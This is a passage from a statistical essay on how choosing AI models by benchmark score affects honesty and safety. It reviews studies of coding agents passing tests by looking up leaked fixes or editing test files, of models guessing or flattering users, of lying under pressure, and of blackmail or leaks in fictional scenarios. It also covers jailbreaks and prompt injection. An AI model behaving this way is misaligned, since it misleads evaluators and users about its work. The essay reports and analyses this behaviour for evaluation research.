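For the top half, k is 0.363. With ρ = 0.50, the formula gives (0.545 − 0.500) / (0.545 + 0.500), or 0.04, which matches the simulation apart from sampling error. For the top 5%, k is 0.138, and the same correlation falls to (0.207 − 0.500) / (0.207 + 0.500), or −0.41.

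| Correlation in the pool | Among the top half | Among the top 30% | Among the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.41 |
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.76 |

(For the top 30%, the 2007 paper prints −0.148 where its own formula gives −0.11.)

The correlation among those selected turns negative whenever ρ is below (1 − k)/(1 + k), which is 0.47 when the top half is selected and 0.76 when the top 5% is. Two qualities that are strongly correlated in the pool can therefore appear to trade off among those selected.

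This is one form of Berkson's paradox, in which two qualities appear related, or their relation changes sign, only because of how the cases were selected. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, described it in the 1940s with the example of hospital patients. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1971 that it affects graduate admissions.

The distortion is greatest when the total gives both qualities equal weight. When Sackett and colleagues gave A three times the weight of B and again removed the lower half, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.13. When they gave A ten times the weight, it fell only to 0.25. Setting separate minimum scores reduces the correlation much less. Removing the lowest quarter on A and then the lowest third of the remainder on B also keeps half of the people, but leaves a correlation of 0.35, because a high score on one test can't make up for a low score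 on the other.

Developers of AI models rarely select with an explicit formula that includes honesty, but they select on a rough total of traits whenever they release a model that impresses staff overall. Users do the same when they abandon models that are weak at everything. If honesty has any weight in those judgments, the correlation between honesty and coding ability will be more negative among the surviving models than in the full pool.

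### Belgian medical students

The effect is large in real data too. Sackett and colleagues analyzed results from the entrance exam for Belgian medical and dental schools, which combined tests of science knowledge and cognitive ability with two other exercises. About 30% of candidates passed. Among the 1,787 who passed and enrolled, scores on the science and cognitive tests correlated at only 0.13, although decades of research had found strong correlations between such tests.

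The researchers knew the total on which the schools had selected, so they could use the formula for indirect restriction, which gave a corrected correlation of 0.46. If they had known only how much the range of cognitive scores had narrowed, and had used the formula for direct restriction, they would have got 0.16 and thought they had corrected for the selection.

Selection also affected the correlation between cognitive ability and the students' later grades in science courses, which was −0.07 before correcting for selection and 0.16 after.

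Compensatory selection can distort a whole body of research. Sackett and colleagues sorted 62 studies of how ability tests correlate with interview ratings. In the 40 studies where the employer had selected on at most one of the two, the average correlation was 0.19. In the 22 where the employer had used both, or might have, it was 0.13. The difference is modest, and the employers may have differed in other ways, but it is in the direction the formula predicts.

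### Above average on both

Selection can raise the averages of two traits while weakening or reversing the correlation between them. In the Belgian data, admitted students averaged 0.99 standard deviations above all candidates in science knowledge and 0.69 above them in cognitive ability, but their scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated.

The general result follows from the correlation between each quality and the total. With equal weights, that correlation is √((1 + ρ)/2), and the average of the selected group on each quality is

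average shift in A = average shift in B = i × √((1 + ρ)/2)

For the top 5% and ρ = 0.50, the selected group averages 1.79 standard deviations above the pool mean on both A and B, even though the two correlate at −0.41 within the group. For ρ = 0, the group averages 1.46 standard deviations above on both, with a correlation of −0.76. So if the better coders among released models are less honest, it doesn't follow that selection has made models less honest. Testing that requires comparing the average honesty of the released models with that of the pool they came from.

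The negative correlation does matter to someone who chooses again from the selected group. Suppose a developer has 400 candidate models whose coding and honesty scores are unrelated, with the same averages and spreads as in the twenty-model example. The developer shortlists the 20 with the highest equally weighted totals. Their honesty averages about 85, compared with 70 for all 400. If a buyer then picks the best coder on the shortlist without considering honesty, that model's honesty will be only about 75 on average, because most models with outstanding coding scores could make the shortlist with ordinary honesty.

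The buyer's model is about ten points less honest than a random pick from the shortlist, but still more honest than a random pick from all 400. Whether choosing by score lowered honesty depends on the comparison, but this buyer is choosing only from the shortlist. Within it, coding and honesty are negatively correlated, so choosing by coding alone lowers expected honesty.

### Did programming contests predict bad engineers?

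In the mid-2000s, a team at Google built a machine-learning model to find which employee features predicted good job performance. The model counted it against employees if they had taken part in programming contests, where people race to solve short coding puzzles. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, mentioned the finding in a recorded talk, and it became widely known as a claim that being good at contests correlates negatively with being good at the job. The claim appeals to people who distrust benchmarks because contest puzzles, much like benchmark tasks, are short, clearly stated and easy to score.

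In 2015, the software engineer Erik Bernhardsson offered an explanation in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good*. He simulated applicants whose contest skill had a slight positive correlation with what matters in the job. When the simulated company hired only on what matters, the correlation among those hired stayed positive, at almost 0.2, because this is direct range restriction, which can't change the sign. When the company also gave too much weight to contests, the correlation turned negative. Reducing that weight made the correlation positive again.

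Bernhardsson concluded that a negative correlation would be a reason to give contests less weight in hiring, but not to avoid people who are good at them. A company can't observe what matters before hiring someone, so it should give some positive weight to any measure that correlates positively with it.

As with the promoted salespeople, a negative correlation among those hired would be evidence against the company's selection method. If the company hired on the best possible prediction of job performance, that prediction would already give contests the right weight. In the bell-curve model, the correlation between contest skill and performance would then have the same sign among employees as among applicants, so a reversed sign points to too much weight on contests. The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. If coding and reliability are positively correlated in a developer's pool but negatively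 correlated among the models it releases, the developer has probably given coding too much weight.

Bartholomew Furrow, who once led engineering for Google's Code Jam contest, gave this account some support in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017). Furrow writes that Google did overvalue contests in the early 2000s, and describes getting an internship with a physics degree, no experience, a good Code Jam result and one phone interview.

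Furrow also thinks the study couldn't support the conclusion people drew from it. The study recorded only whether someone had taken part in contests, so the winner of a major tournament got the same label as someone who had lost a minor regional round. The negative number was one weight among many in a model whose features overlapped. Furrow gives an example from a system that predicts clicks on advertisements. A feature marking that the user and the advertiser were both in Germany could have a negative weight just because another feature, marking a user in Germany and a German word in the advertisement, had already raised the prediction too much. Someone who looked only at the first weight would think that Germans avoid German advertisers.

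Norvig later wrote that he regretted the confusion. The correlation existed in a small initial data set but disappeared when more data came in. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlation and can then make up a story about it.

Bernhardsson's simulation is still mathematically correct, but the correlation it explained disappeared with more data. Contest results may still be useful for choosing among applicants, because a company would see a correlation near zero among its employees either if contests had no bearing on the job or if they were helpful and the company gave them somewhat too much weight.

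Researchers can easily make the same mistake with small groups of AI models. Among 20 models, two unrelated traits will have a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 about one time in five, and a researcher who compares many traits will find several such pairs. *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026) reports a trade-off between two safety benchmarks that appeared in a small panel of models and disappeared in a larger one.

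## High scores gained by cheating, guessing or flattery

A model can pass a coding benchmark's tests by finding the official solution and copying it. Cheating like this raises the score directly, so it will be more common among the top scorers than among all the candidates, even if models that cheat are no better or worse at coding than the rest.

### A few cheats in a large pool

Suppose 5% of a large pool of models cheat, and cheating adds two standard deviations to a model's score. The honest models' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the cheats' scores follow one centred on 2. Half of the cheats then score above 2, but only 2.28% of the honest models do, so

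share of cheats above 2 = (0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.0228) = 54%

Above 3, the share is 86%.

| Models selected | Share that cheat | Average real ability | Average if no model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 1 | 22% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Scores above 2 | 54% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Scores above 3 | 86% | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Scores above 4 | 97% | 2.4 | 4.2 |

A company that picks the highest-scoring of twenty models from this pool gets a cheat about 42% of the time. The shift formula, correlation times selection intensity, gives about 21%. This is too low because it treats the share of cheats as rising in a straight line with the score, when most of the rise here is among the top scores, where the company is choosing.

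In this example, selecting for higher scores still finds more capable models, but the gains are small. A model that scores 3 has an expected real ability of 1.52, hardly more than the 1.44 of a model that scores 2, because the higher score is also stronger evidence of cheating. If cheating added three standard deviations, the expected ability would be 1.43 at a score of 2 and only 0.52 at a score of 3. Even a buyer who cared only about coding, not honesty, would then do better with the lower-scoring model.

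### Errors with heavy tails

This is a special case of a more general problem. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To find out when it holds, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the sum of the true goal and an error:

M = G + ξ

How G changes as someone selects ever higher values of M depends on the tails, meaning how common extreme values are. Wealth has a heavy tail, while human height has a light one, since nobody is three times as tall as the average person.

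If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, harder selection keeps improving the goal. Each extra point of M adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of G, as in the calculation for the winner's curse. The correlation between M and G among the selected shrinks towards zero, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang count as a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But range restriction produces the same decline, so it isn't a sign of harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

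Power-law errors, which have heavy tails, behave differently. If an error is known to be at least x, its expected size is

x(β − 1)/(β − 2)

where β describes how quickly large errors become rare. With β = 3.5, an error of at least 10 averages about 17. A bell-curve error of at least 10 standard deviations would average only about 10.1. Now let the goal lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only a huge error can produce a huge M, and next to such an error it hardly matters whether G is 0 or 1. As selection gets harder, the expected goal therefore rises at first and then falls back to the pool's average.

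El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when a measure's errors follow a power law, selection can become counterproductive if the share chosen is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. This threshold is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Almost all selection by benchmark would fall below it if benchmark errors followed a power law, but the rule doesn't apply to bell-curve errors.

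If the error is independent of the goal, the worst outcome in this setting is that selection doesn't improve the goal. Selection can push the goal below the pool's average only if large errors go with bad values of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, selecting on M can make the expected goal fall without limit, even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors go with small values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the relation between error and goal can matter more than the tail's thickness. Cheating creates this kind of relation if the chooser's goal includes honesty, because the models with the largest errors in their scores are the dishonest ones.

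A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates how large the harm can be. They drew 100,000 settings for an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The measure underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8, which most people would consider good. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting available.

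It is less clear that real scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models, programs that learn to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use these predictions as a score in training. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a trained model can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before. But the reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

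Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the measure leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit how hard they optimise, since nobody can find the breaking point in advance. That seems too pessimistic for choosing a finished model, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100% and so its error can't grow without limit. The practical danger is closer to the pool with 5% of cheats, where a shortcut lifts some models to scores that honest work rarely reaches. Developers can look for shortcuts by reading what the models did.

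### Coding agents that look up the answer

Scale AI, a company that makes benchmarks and training data, did this on a large scale in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed tasks from five benchmarks. In one of these, SWE-bench Pro, the agent gets a copy of a real software project and has to fix a problem in it. Some copies still held the project's later history, including the programmers' eventual fix.

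Automated judges read each run, and a second judge challenged the first one's verdict. A run counted as a violation only if it contained evidence that the agent knowingly chose a specific way around the task and that this had a bearing on the grade. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. Those were presumably the easier cases, so the judges' accuracy on the others is uncertain.

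The violation rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. These rates cover only tasks that the models being compared had passed. The counts for all the tasks they tried are:

| Model | Tasks tried | Passed | Passed with a violation | Passed without one |
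|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (three attempts per task) | 70 | 66 | 22 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 96 |

(The last column includes some passes that the judges thought undeserved but not deliberate, 29 of them by GPT-5.1 Codex.)

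Fable 5 had a pass rate of 74% and Fable 5.1 had 51%, so a buyer who compared pass rates would choose Fable 5. If only passes without a violation count, Fable 5.1 leads by 46% to 19%. Fable 5 could probably have solved some of the 39 tasks where it looked up the answer without doing so, but it would have needed to solve about half of them to draw level. Of the tasks that counted in the comparison, Fable 5.1 failed 13 that Fable 5 passed, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those.

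Luo and colleagues don't credit the later drop to better alignment. They analysed existing runs in which the agents didn't all have the same access to project history or the internet, so a change in the set-up may explain part of the drop. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer of the tasks that invite cheating, but this doesn't explain the whole drop, because the rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Claude models passed.

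How often models cheat depends heavily on opportunity. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate was above 13%. In one task on another benchmark, three models had passed by downloading an existing description of an industrial robot that they were meant to reconstruct. When the researchers cut off internet access and gave each model three new attempts, only Fable 5 passed, in one of its three attempts.

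Agents also try to cheat when cheating can't succeed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the answers from the test environment and found that nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest tasks. An audit of passing runs misses these attempts because they don't produce a pass.

### Why other studies find less cheating in stronger models

Two other studies seem to contradict the rise that Scale AI found. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to a whole operating-system kernel. The agent could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test would require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues define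 reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. The gap also grew with task size. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks that take under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those that take over 25,000.

Some of the gap plainly came from cheating. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails to make the parts work together will also have a gap. Stronger models pass more of the hidden tests because they are better programmers, which shrinks the gap whether or not they are more honest.

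SpecBench also tested selection by score directly. In one of its three search methods, the agent kept revising its program and retained the version that did best on the visible tests. This method produced the largest gap with OpenAI's Codex agent, but a different method produced the largest gap with OpenCode, an open-source agent. When almost every version passes nearly all the visible tests, the score barely distinguishes good programs from bad ones.

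In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming puzzles and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. On puzzles with clear instructions, outright cheating was rare, at 2.1% for Claude Code and 0.7% each for Codex and Google's Gemini agent. On nine puzzles with unclear instructions or faulty tests, where honest work might not pass, the rate ranged from 22% to 44%. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, but across all developers there was no clear trend over time. Gabor and colleagues warn that as models improve, cheating may move to tasks harder than the ones in their set.

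The studies also calculate cheating rates from different totals. Luo and colleagues count successful cheating as a share of passes, while Gabor and colleagues count all detected cheating, successful or not, as a share of all puzzles attempted. For example, an older model might try 100 tasks, solve 40 honestly and try to cheat on 30, succeeding on 10 of those. A newer model might solve 60 honestly and try to cheat on 25, succeeding on 24.

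| Way of counting | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passes gained by cheating | 10 of 50 (20%) | 24 of 84 (29%) |
| Share of tasks on which it tried to cheat | 30 of 100 (30%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

The newer model tries to cheat less often than the older one, but more of its passes come from cheating because it is better at it. Cheating adds 24 points to the newer model's score and 10 to the older model's. The two kinds of study can therefore both be right. How often a model tries to cheat matters to someone worried about its character, while the effect on a ranking depends on how many points cheating adds to each model's score.

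### Guessing when unsure

Guessing also raises scores, though it breaks no rules. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with the same knowledge. When they don't know an answer, Model A says so and Model B guesses. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero, so Model B scores higher on average.

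A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should then answer only if it is more than t confident. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

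Suppose two models, A and B, take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both know 60 of the answers, and Model B guesses the other 40, getting 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Penalty for an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 point | 60 | 60 |
| 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

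OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. It answered 51 more questions per hundred than the newer model but got only two more right. If each correct answer earned one point, deducting more than about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking.

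Guessing raises scores much less on tests that require a specific answer than on multiple-choice tests. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. However, a two-point gain can still decide the order of nearly tied models.

Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to imitate text will invent some answers even if all the text is true, so right-or-wrong grading isn't the original cause. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument about grading explains why developers don't remove more of these errors later, and which of two equally knowledgeable models will score higher on a benchmark. Real models also differ in knowledge, so measurements across many models are needed to find out whether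 the more accurate ones are less willing to admit ignorance.

### How users' approval favoured a flatterer

Flattery raised the scores that users gave the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. OpenAI's account is detailed enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward to the training based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

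The small trial with users was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had made the model better at winning approval, and the trial showed that people approved of it. A second measurement can catch the errors of the first only if it doesn't share them, and here the errors were largely the same.

The expert testers were the only independent check, and OpenAI set aside the doubts some of them raised. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time but hadn't told the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

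Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The episode doesn't establish that training on people's preferences is the main source of flattery in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present before that stage, after the models had learned from example answers. On flattery in personal advice, for instance, one model went from 41% to 77% after learning from example answers, then fell to 74% after preference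 training.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because the three open models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, while OpenAI had added a reward from users' clicks to a model that was already in use. But the findings suggest that a developer who removed the thumbs-up reward would still have a fairly sycophantic model.

### Choosing a cheat and training one

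Training on a score can teach a model to cheat, whereas picking the top scorer from a pool doesn't. The calculation for a pool in which 5% of models cheat also applies to training, with attempts at a task in place of models.

Suppose a model copies a leaked answer in 5% of its attempts, and those attempts always pass. On an easy task where 90% of honest attempts pass, copying accounts for about 6% of the passes. On a hard task where only 2% of honest attempts pass, it accounts for 72%. On hard tasks, a developer who rewards every pass is therefore mostly rewarding copying, and the model will copy more in the next round. This fits Gui's finding that models search for answers mainly when the task is hard. Gui gives a similar explanation, that models learned the habit in training environments where the answer had leaked.

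The Scale AI audit can't separate the effect of training from the effect of choosing a checkpoint. Fable 5 may have cheated more than Opus 4.7 because its training rewarded cheating, because Anthropic chose a checkpoint that had scored higher by cheating, or because a more capable model is better at finding a hidden answer. Anthropic could measure the effect of choosing by auditing all the checkpoints it saved and comparing the one it released with their average. It could measure the effect of training by auditing the same model before and after a round of training.

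Training, rather than selection, probably caused most of the increase in GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI was choosing between its current model and one new candidate, and a choice between two models can't shift a trait far unless they already differ a lot. These two did because the new reward used in training had changed the candidate. The choice still mattered, since keeping the old model would have spared users the flattery.

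### When only one of two tasks pays

Buyers who choose by score also influence what developers work on next. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of effect in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines how employers should pay people whose jobs have several parts. If a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity or clear speech. This can happen even if every teacher cares about both.

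A simple version of the model shows when to expect it. A developer puts effort a into the benchmark score and effort b into honesty. The market pays s for each unit of a, and the developer has its own reasons, worth v per unit, to care about b. Its payoff is

s·a + v·b − ½a² − ½b² − k·a·b

The squared terms mean that each kind of effort gets more expensive as the developer does more of it. The last term describes how far the two compete for the same staff, computing time and training data. The developer does best when

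b = (v − k·s) / (1 − k²)

With v = 1 and k = 0.5, raising s from 1 to 1.5 doubles the effort on the score, from 0.67 to 1.33, and halves the effort on honesty, from 0.67 to 0.33. The developer cares about honesty as much as before, but time spent on it now costs more in lost sales.

The result depends on k. If k is zero, paying more for the score has no effect on honesty. If k is negative, because work on the score and work on honesty help each other, honesty improves. Maier and colleagues make the stronger claim that optimising a measure will sacrifice any amount of what it omits for the smallest gain. In this model, that happens only if the two efforts compete and the developer has no reason of its own to care about honesty. Real developers have some reasons, such as lawsuits, reputation and the opinions of their staff.

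Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure an important part of a job, it may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the part it can measure. OpenAI's account contains a small example of the imbalance they described. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but its pre-launch checks included tests of mathematics and coding and didn't yet include this work.

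A comparison of the models now on sale wouldn't reveal a shift in developers' effort. If every developer moves effort from honesty to coding at the same time, all of their next models will be less honest than they would otherwise have been, but the correlation between coding and honesty across those models could still be zero or positive.

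## Honesty, safety and robustness compared with capability across models

The shift formula uses the correlation between a trait and the score among the candidates to predict how choosing by score will change the trait. Researchers have measured such correlations across dozens of models, usually with general capability in place of a single benchmark score. The correlations range from −0.60 to +0.72 and differ in sign even for the same test of honesty.

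### Lying and being wrong

A model that gives a false answer may be lying, or it may not know the right one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it believes, and what it believes with the truth. A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. It lies if its statement differs from its belief, so a model with many false beliefs can still be perfectly honest.

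Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact that someone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first ask the model about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A pressure prompt written by a person then gives the model a reason to say something false. It may ask for an invented statistic or for the next part of a draft that already contains falsehoods. Another language model reads the responses and records what each one asserts. On 150 examples the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdict matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

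Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (rank correlation +0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). If the same pattern held among the models a company chooses from, picking the most capable one would make lying considerably more common.

The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie. Refusals, vague answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief to contradict all count as not lying, so a weak model can score well without often telling the truth.

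| Model | Accurate | Plainly honest | Lies | Neither | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 24.7% | 44.9% | 30.4% | 55.1 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gets a higher honesty score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Claude gives plainly honest answers more than three times as often. Across the 32 models in the paper's full results, accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.55 with the honesty score but +0.10 with the share of plainly honest answers. Evasion doesn't fully explain the negative correlation, because the honest share still correlates with accuracy at −0.49 when only honest answers and lies are counted.

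When Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the examples on which a model had no consistent belief, the correlation between honesty and training computation was still negative but weaker. It disappeared when they also applied a stricter rule, under which a model counts as lying if it lies in any of ten tries. In their online announcement, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers therefore say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

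A later forum analysis, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, used the same benchmark and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared newer models' MASK honesty scores with their scores on three capability benchmarks. The correlation was +0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles (26 models), and +0.47 with LiveBench, a broad, regularly updated test (24 models). The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was only +0.15 (28 models, 95% interval −0.21 to +0.50). Gemini 2.5 Pro lied unusually often for such a capable model, and excluding it raised all three correlations.

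The two analyses cover different sets of models. The original ranges from models with half a billion parameters, which often have no belief to contradict, to the largest of early 2025, a wider range than any buyer would shortlist. The forum analysis is closer to a buyer's situation because it compares models by benchmark scores rather than by training computation. However, its author points out that a third factor, such as the amount of training on human feedback, could raise both honesty and capability. A capable model might also recognise the scenarios as fictional and behave well only for the test.

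MASK tests lying under pressure, and some of its examples ask the model to write falsehoods for someone else to use. Admitting ignorance, the kind of honesty in the example of the twenty models, is different. The number of wrong answers is a poor measure of it because a model that knows more has fewer chances to be wrong. A better measure is how often the model answers anyway when it doesn't get the question right:

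bluffing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In the SimpleQA results described earlier, o4-mini had a bluffing rate of 99% (75/76) and gpt-5-thinking-mini had a rate of 33% (26/78), although their accuracy was almost the same. Two models can't establish a correlation, but they show that this kind of honesty can vary widely between models with similar accuracy. The City of Amsterdam also found, in tests of more than 30 models, that high factuality didn't imply high honesty.

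The relation between model size and truthfulness has also reversed before. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues write that larger models at first did worse on it, because they had learned more of the misconceptions, and that still larger models then did better.

### Safety tests that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the MASK researchers, compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A company could then present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

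Given those correlations, anyone who chooses a model by capability will also tend to get one with a high safety score. But if the safety test mostly measures knowledge, the correlation arises largely because both tests measure the same thing, and it is little evidence of how the model will behave. *Safetywashing* adds that a low correlation doesn't prove a safety test is good, since a test that measured only noise would have one too.

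The audit *Safety, or Just Capability*, from July 2026, compares capability with behaviour more directly. It measures capability by averaging scores on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

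Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, capability, measured by knowledge, correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks and at +0.60 with success at simulated customer service. Choosing from this group by knowledge would therefore have tended to favor models that were better at customer service but more likely to blackmail someone or leak information.

The correlation weakened as the researchers added models. It was +0.07 among the 19 new models and −0.16 among all 40 with usable results. The 95% intervals for the original 21 models (−0.85 to +0.09) and for all 40 (−0.54 to +0.22) both include zero. The interval for the change in correlation also includes zero, so the audit doesn't establish that newer models behave differently. The −0.16 doesn't independently confirm a weak negative relation either, because the 40 models include the 21 that suggested it.

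With a correlation of −0.16 and the best of twenty models, the shift formula gives

average shift = −0.16 × 1.87 = −0.30 standard deviations

Scores on this test have a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across models. The chosen model would therefore blackmail or leak in about 8 more of every 100 decisions than the average candidate. The ends of the interval correspond to 26 more and 11 fewer.

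This calculation assumes that the company chooses by the same mixture of MMLU and GPQA. A coding score could have a different correlation with blackmail. The twenty candidates must also resemble a random draw from the 40 models, so the result doesn't apply to twenty checkpoints of one model. The relation must be roughly linear up to the highest scores, and behaviour in invented scenarios must carry over to real work. The last assumption is the least certain, because scores on the blackmail and leaking halves of the test agree only moderately, which suggests that even a change of fictional scenario can reorder the models.

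Even if all of this is true, the 8 points are small compared with the differences among models of similar capability. Among three models with nearly the same level of knowledge, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. By testing its candidates for this behaviour, a company could gain far more than it would lose, on average, by choosing on knowledge alone.

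### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

A robust model keeps behaving as it should when someone attacks it or when a request takes an unusual form. One kind of attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get a model to ignore its safety training. The audit put 50 forbidden requests to each model in three jailbreak formats. In one format, half of the 22 models originally tested refused every request, so that format alone could not distinguish between them.

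The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41. The interval for the larger group, +0.03 to +0.60, barely excludes zero. In that group, choosing the model with the highest knowledge score out of twenty would raise resistance by about 0.64 standard deviations. The same choice slightly increases blackmail on average, so a single figure for "safety" would hide two opposite effects.

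Another kind of attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The audit measured resistance to these attacks with the InjecAgent benchmark. Across the 18 models that completed the main safety tests, this resistance has a rank correlation of about +0.30 with the GPQA scores their developers reported. The smallest GPT-4.1 model resisted 94% of the attacks, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B resisted 31%.

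The injection scores depend on how the test counts responses it can't interpret. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid responses to only 116 of 300 attacks and resisted 32% of those 116. Its score is 12% if every invalid response counts as a successful attack and 74% if every one counts as safe. Less capable models gave more invalid responses, so this choice also affects the correlation between injection scores and capability.

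### Getting easy questions right every time

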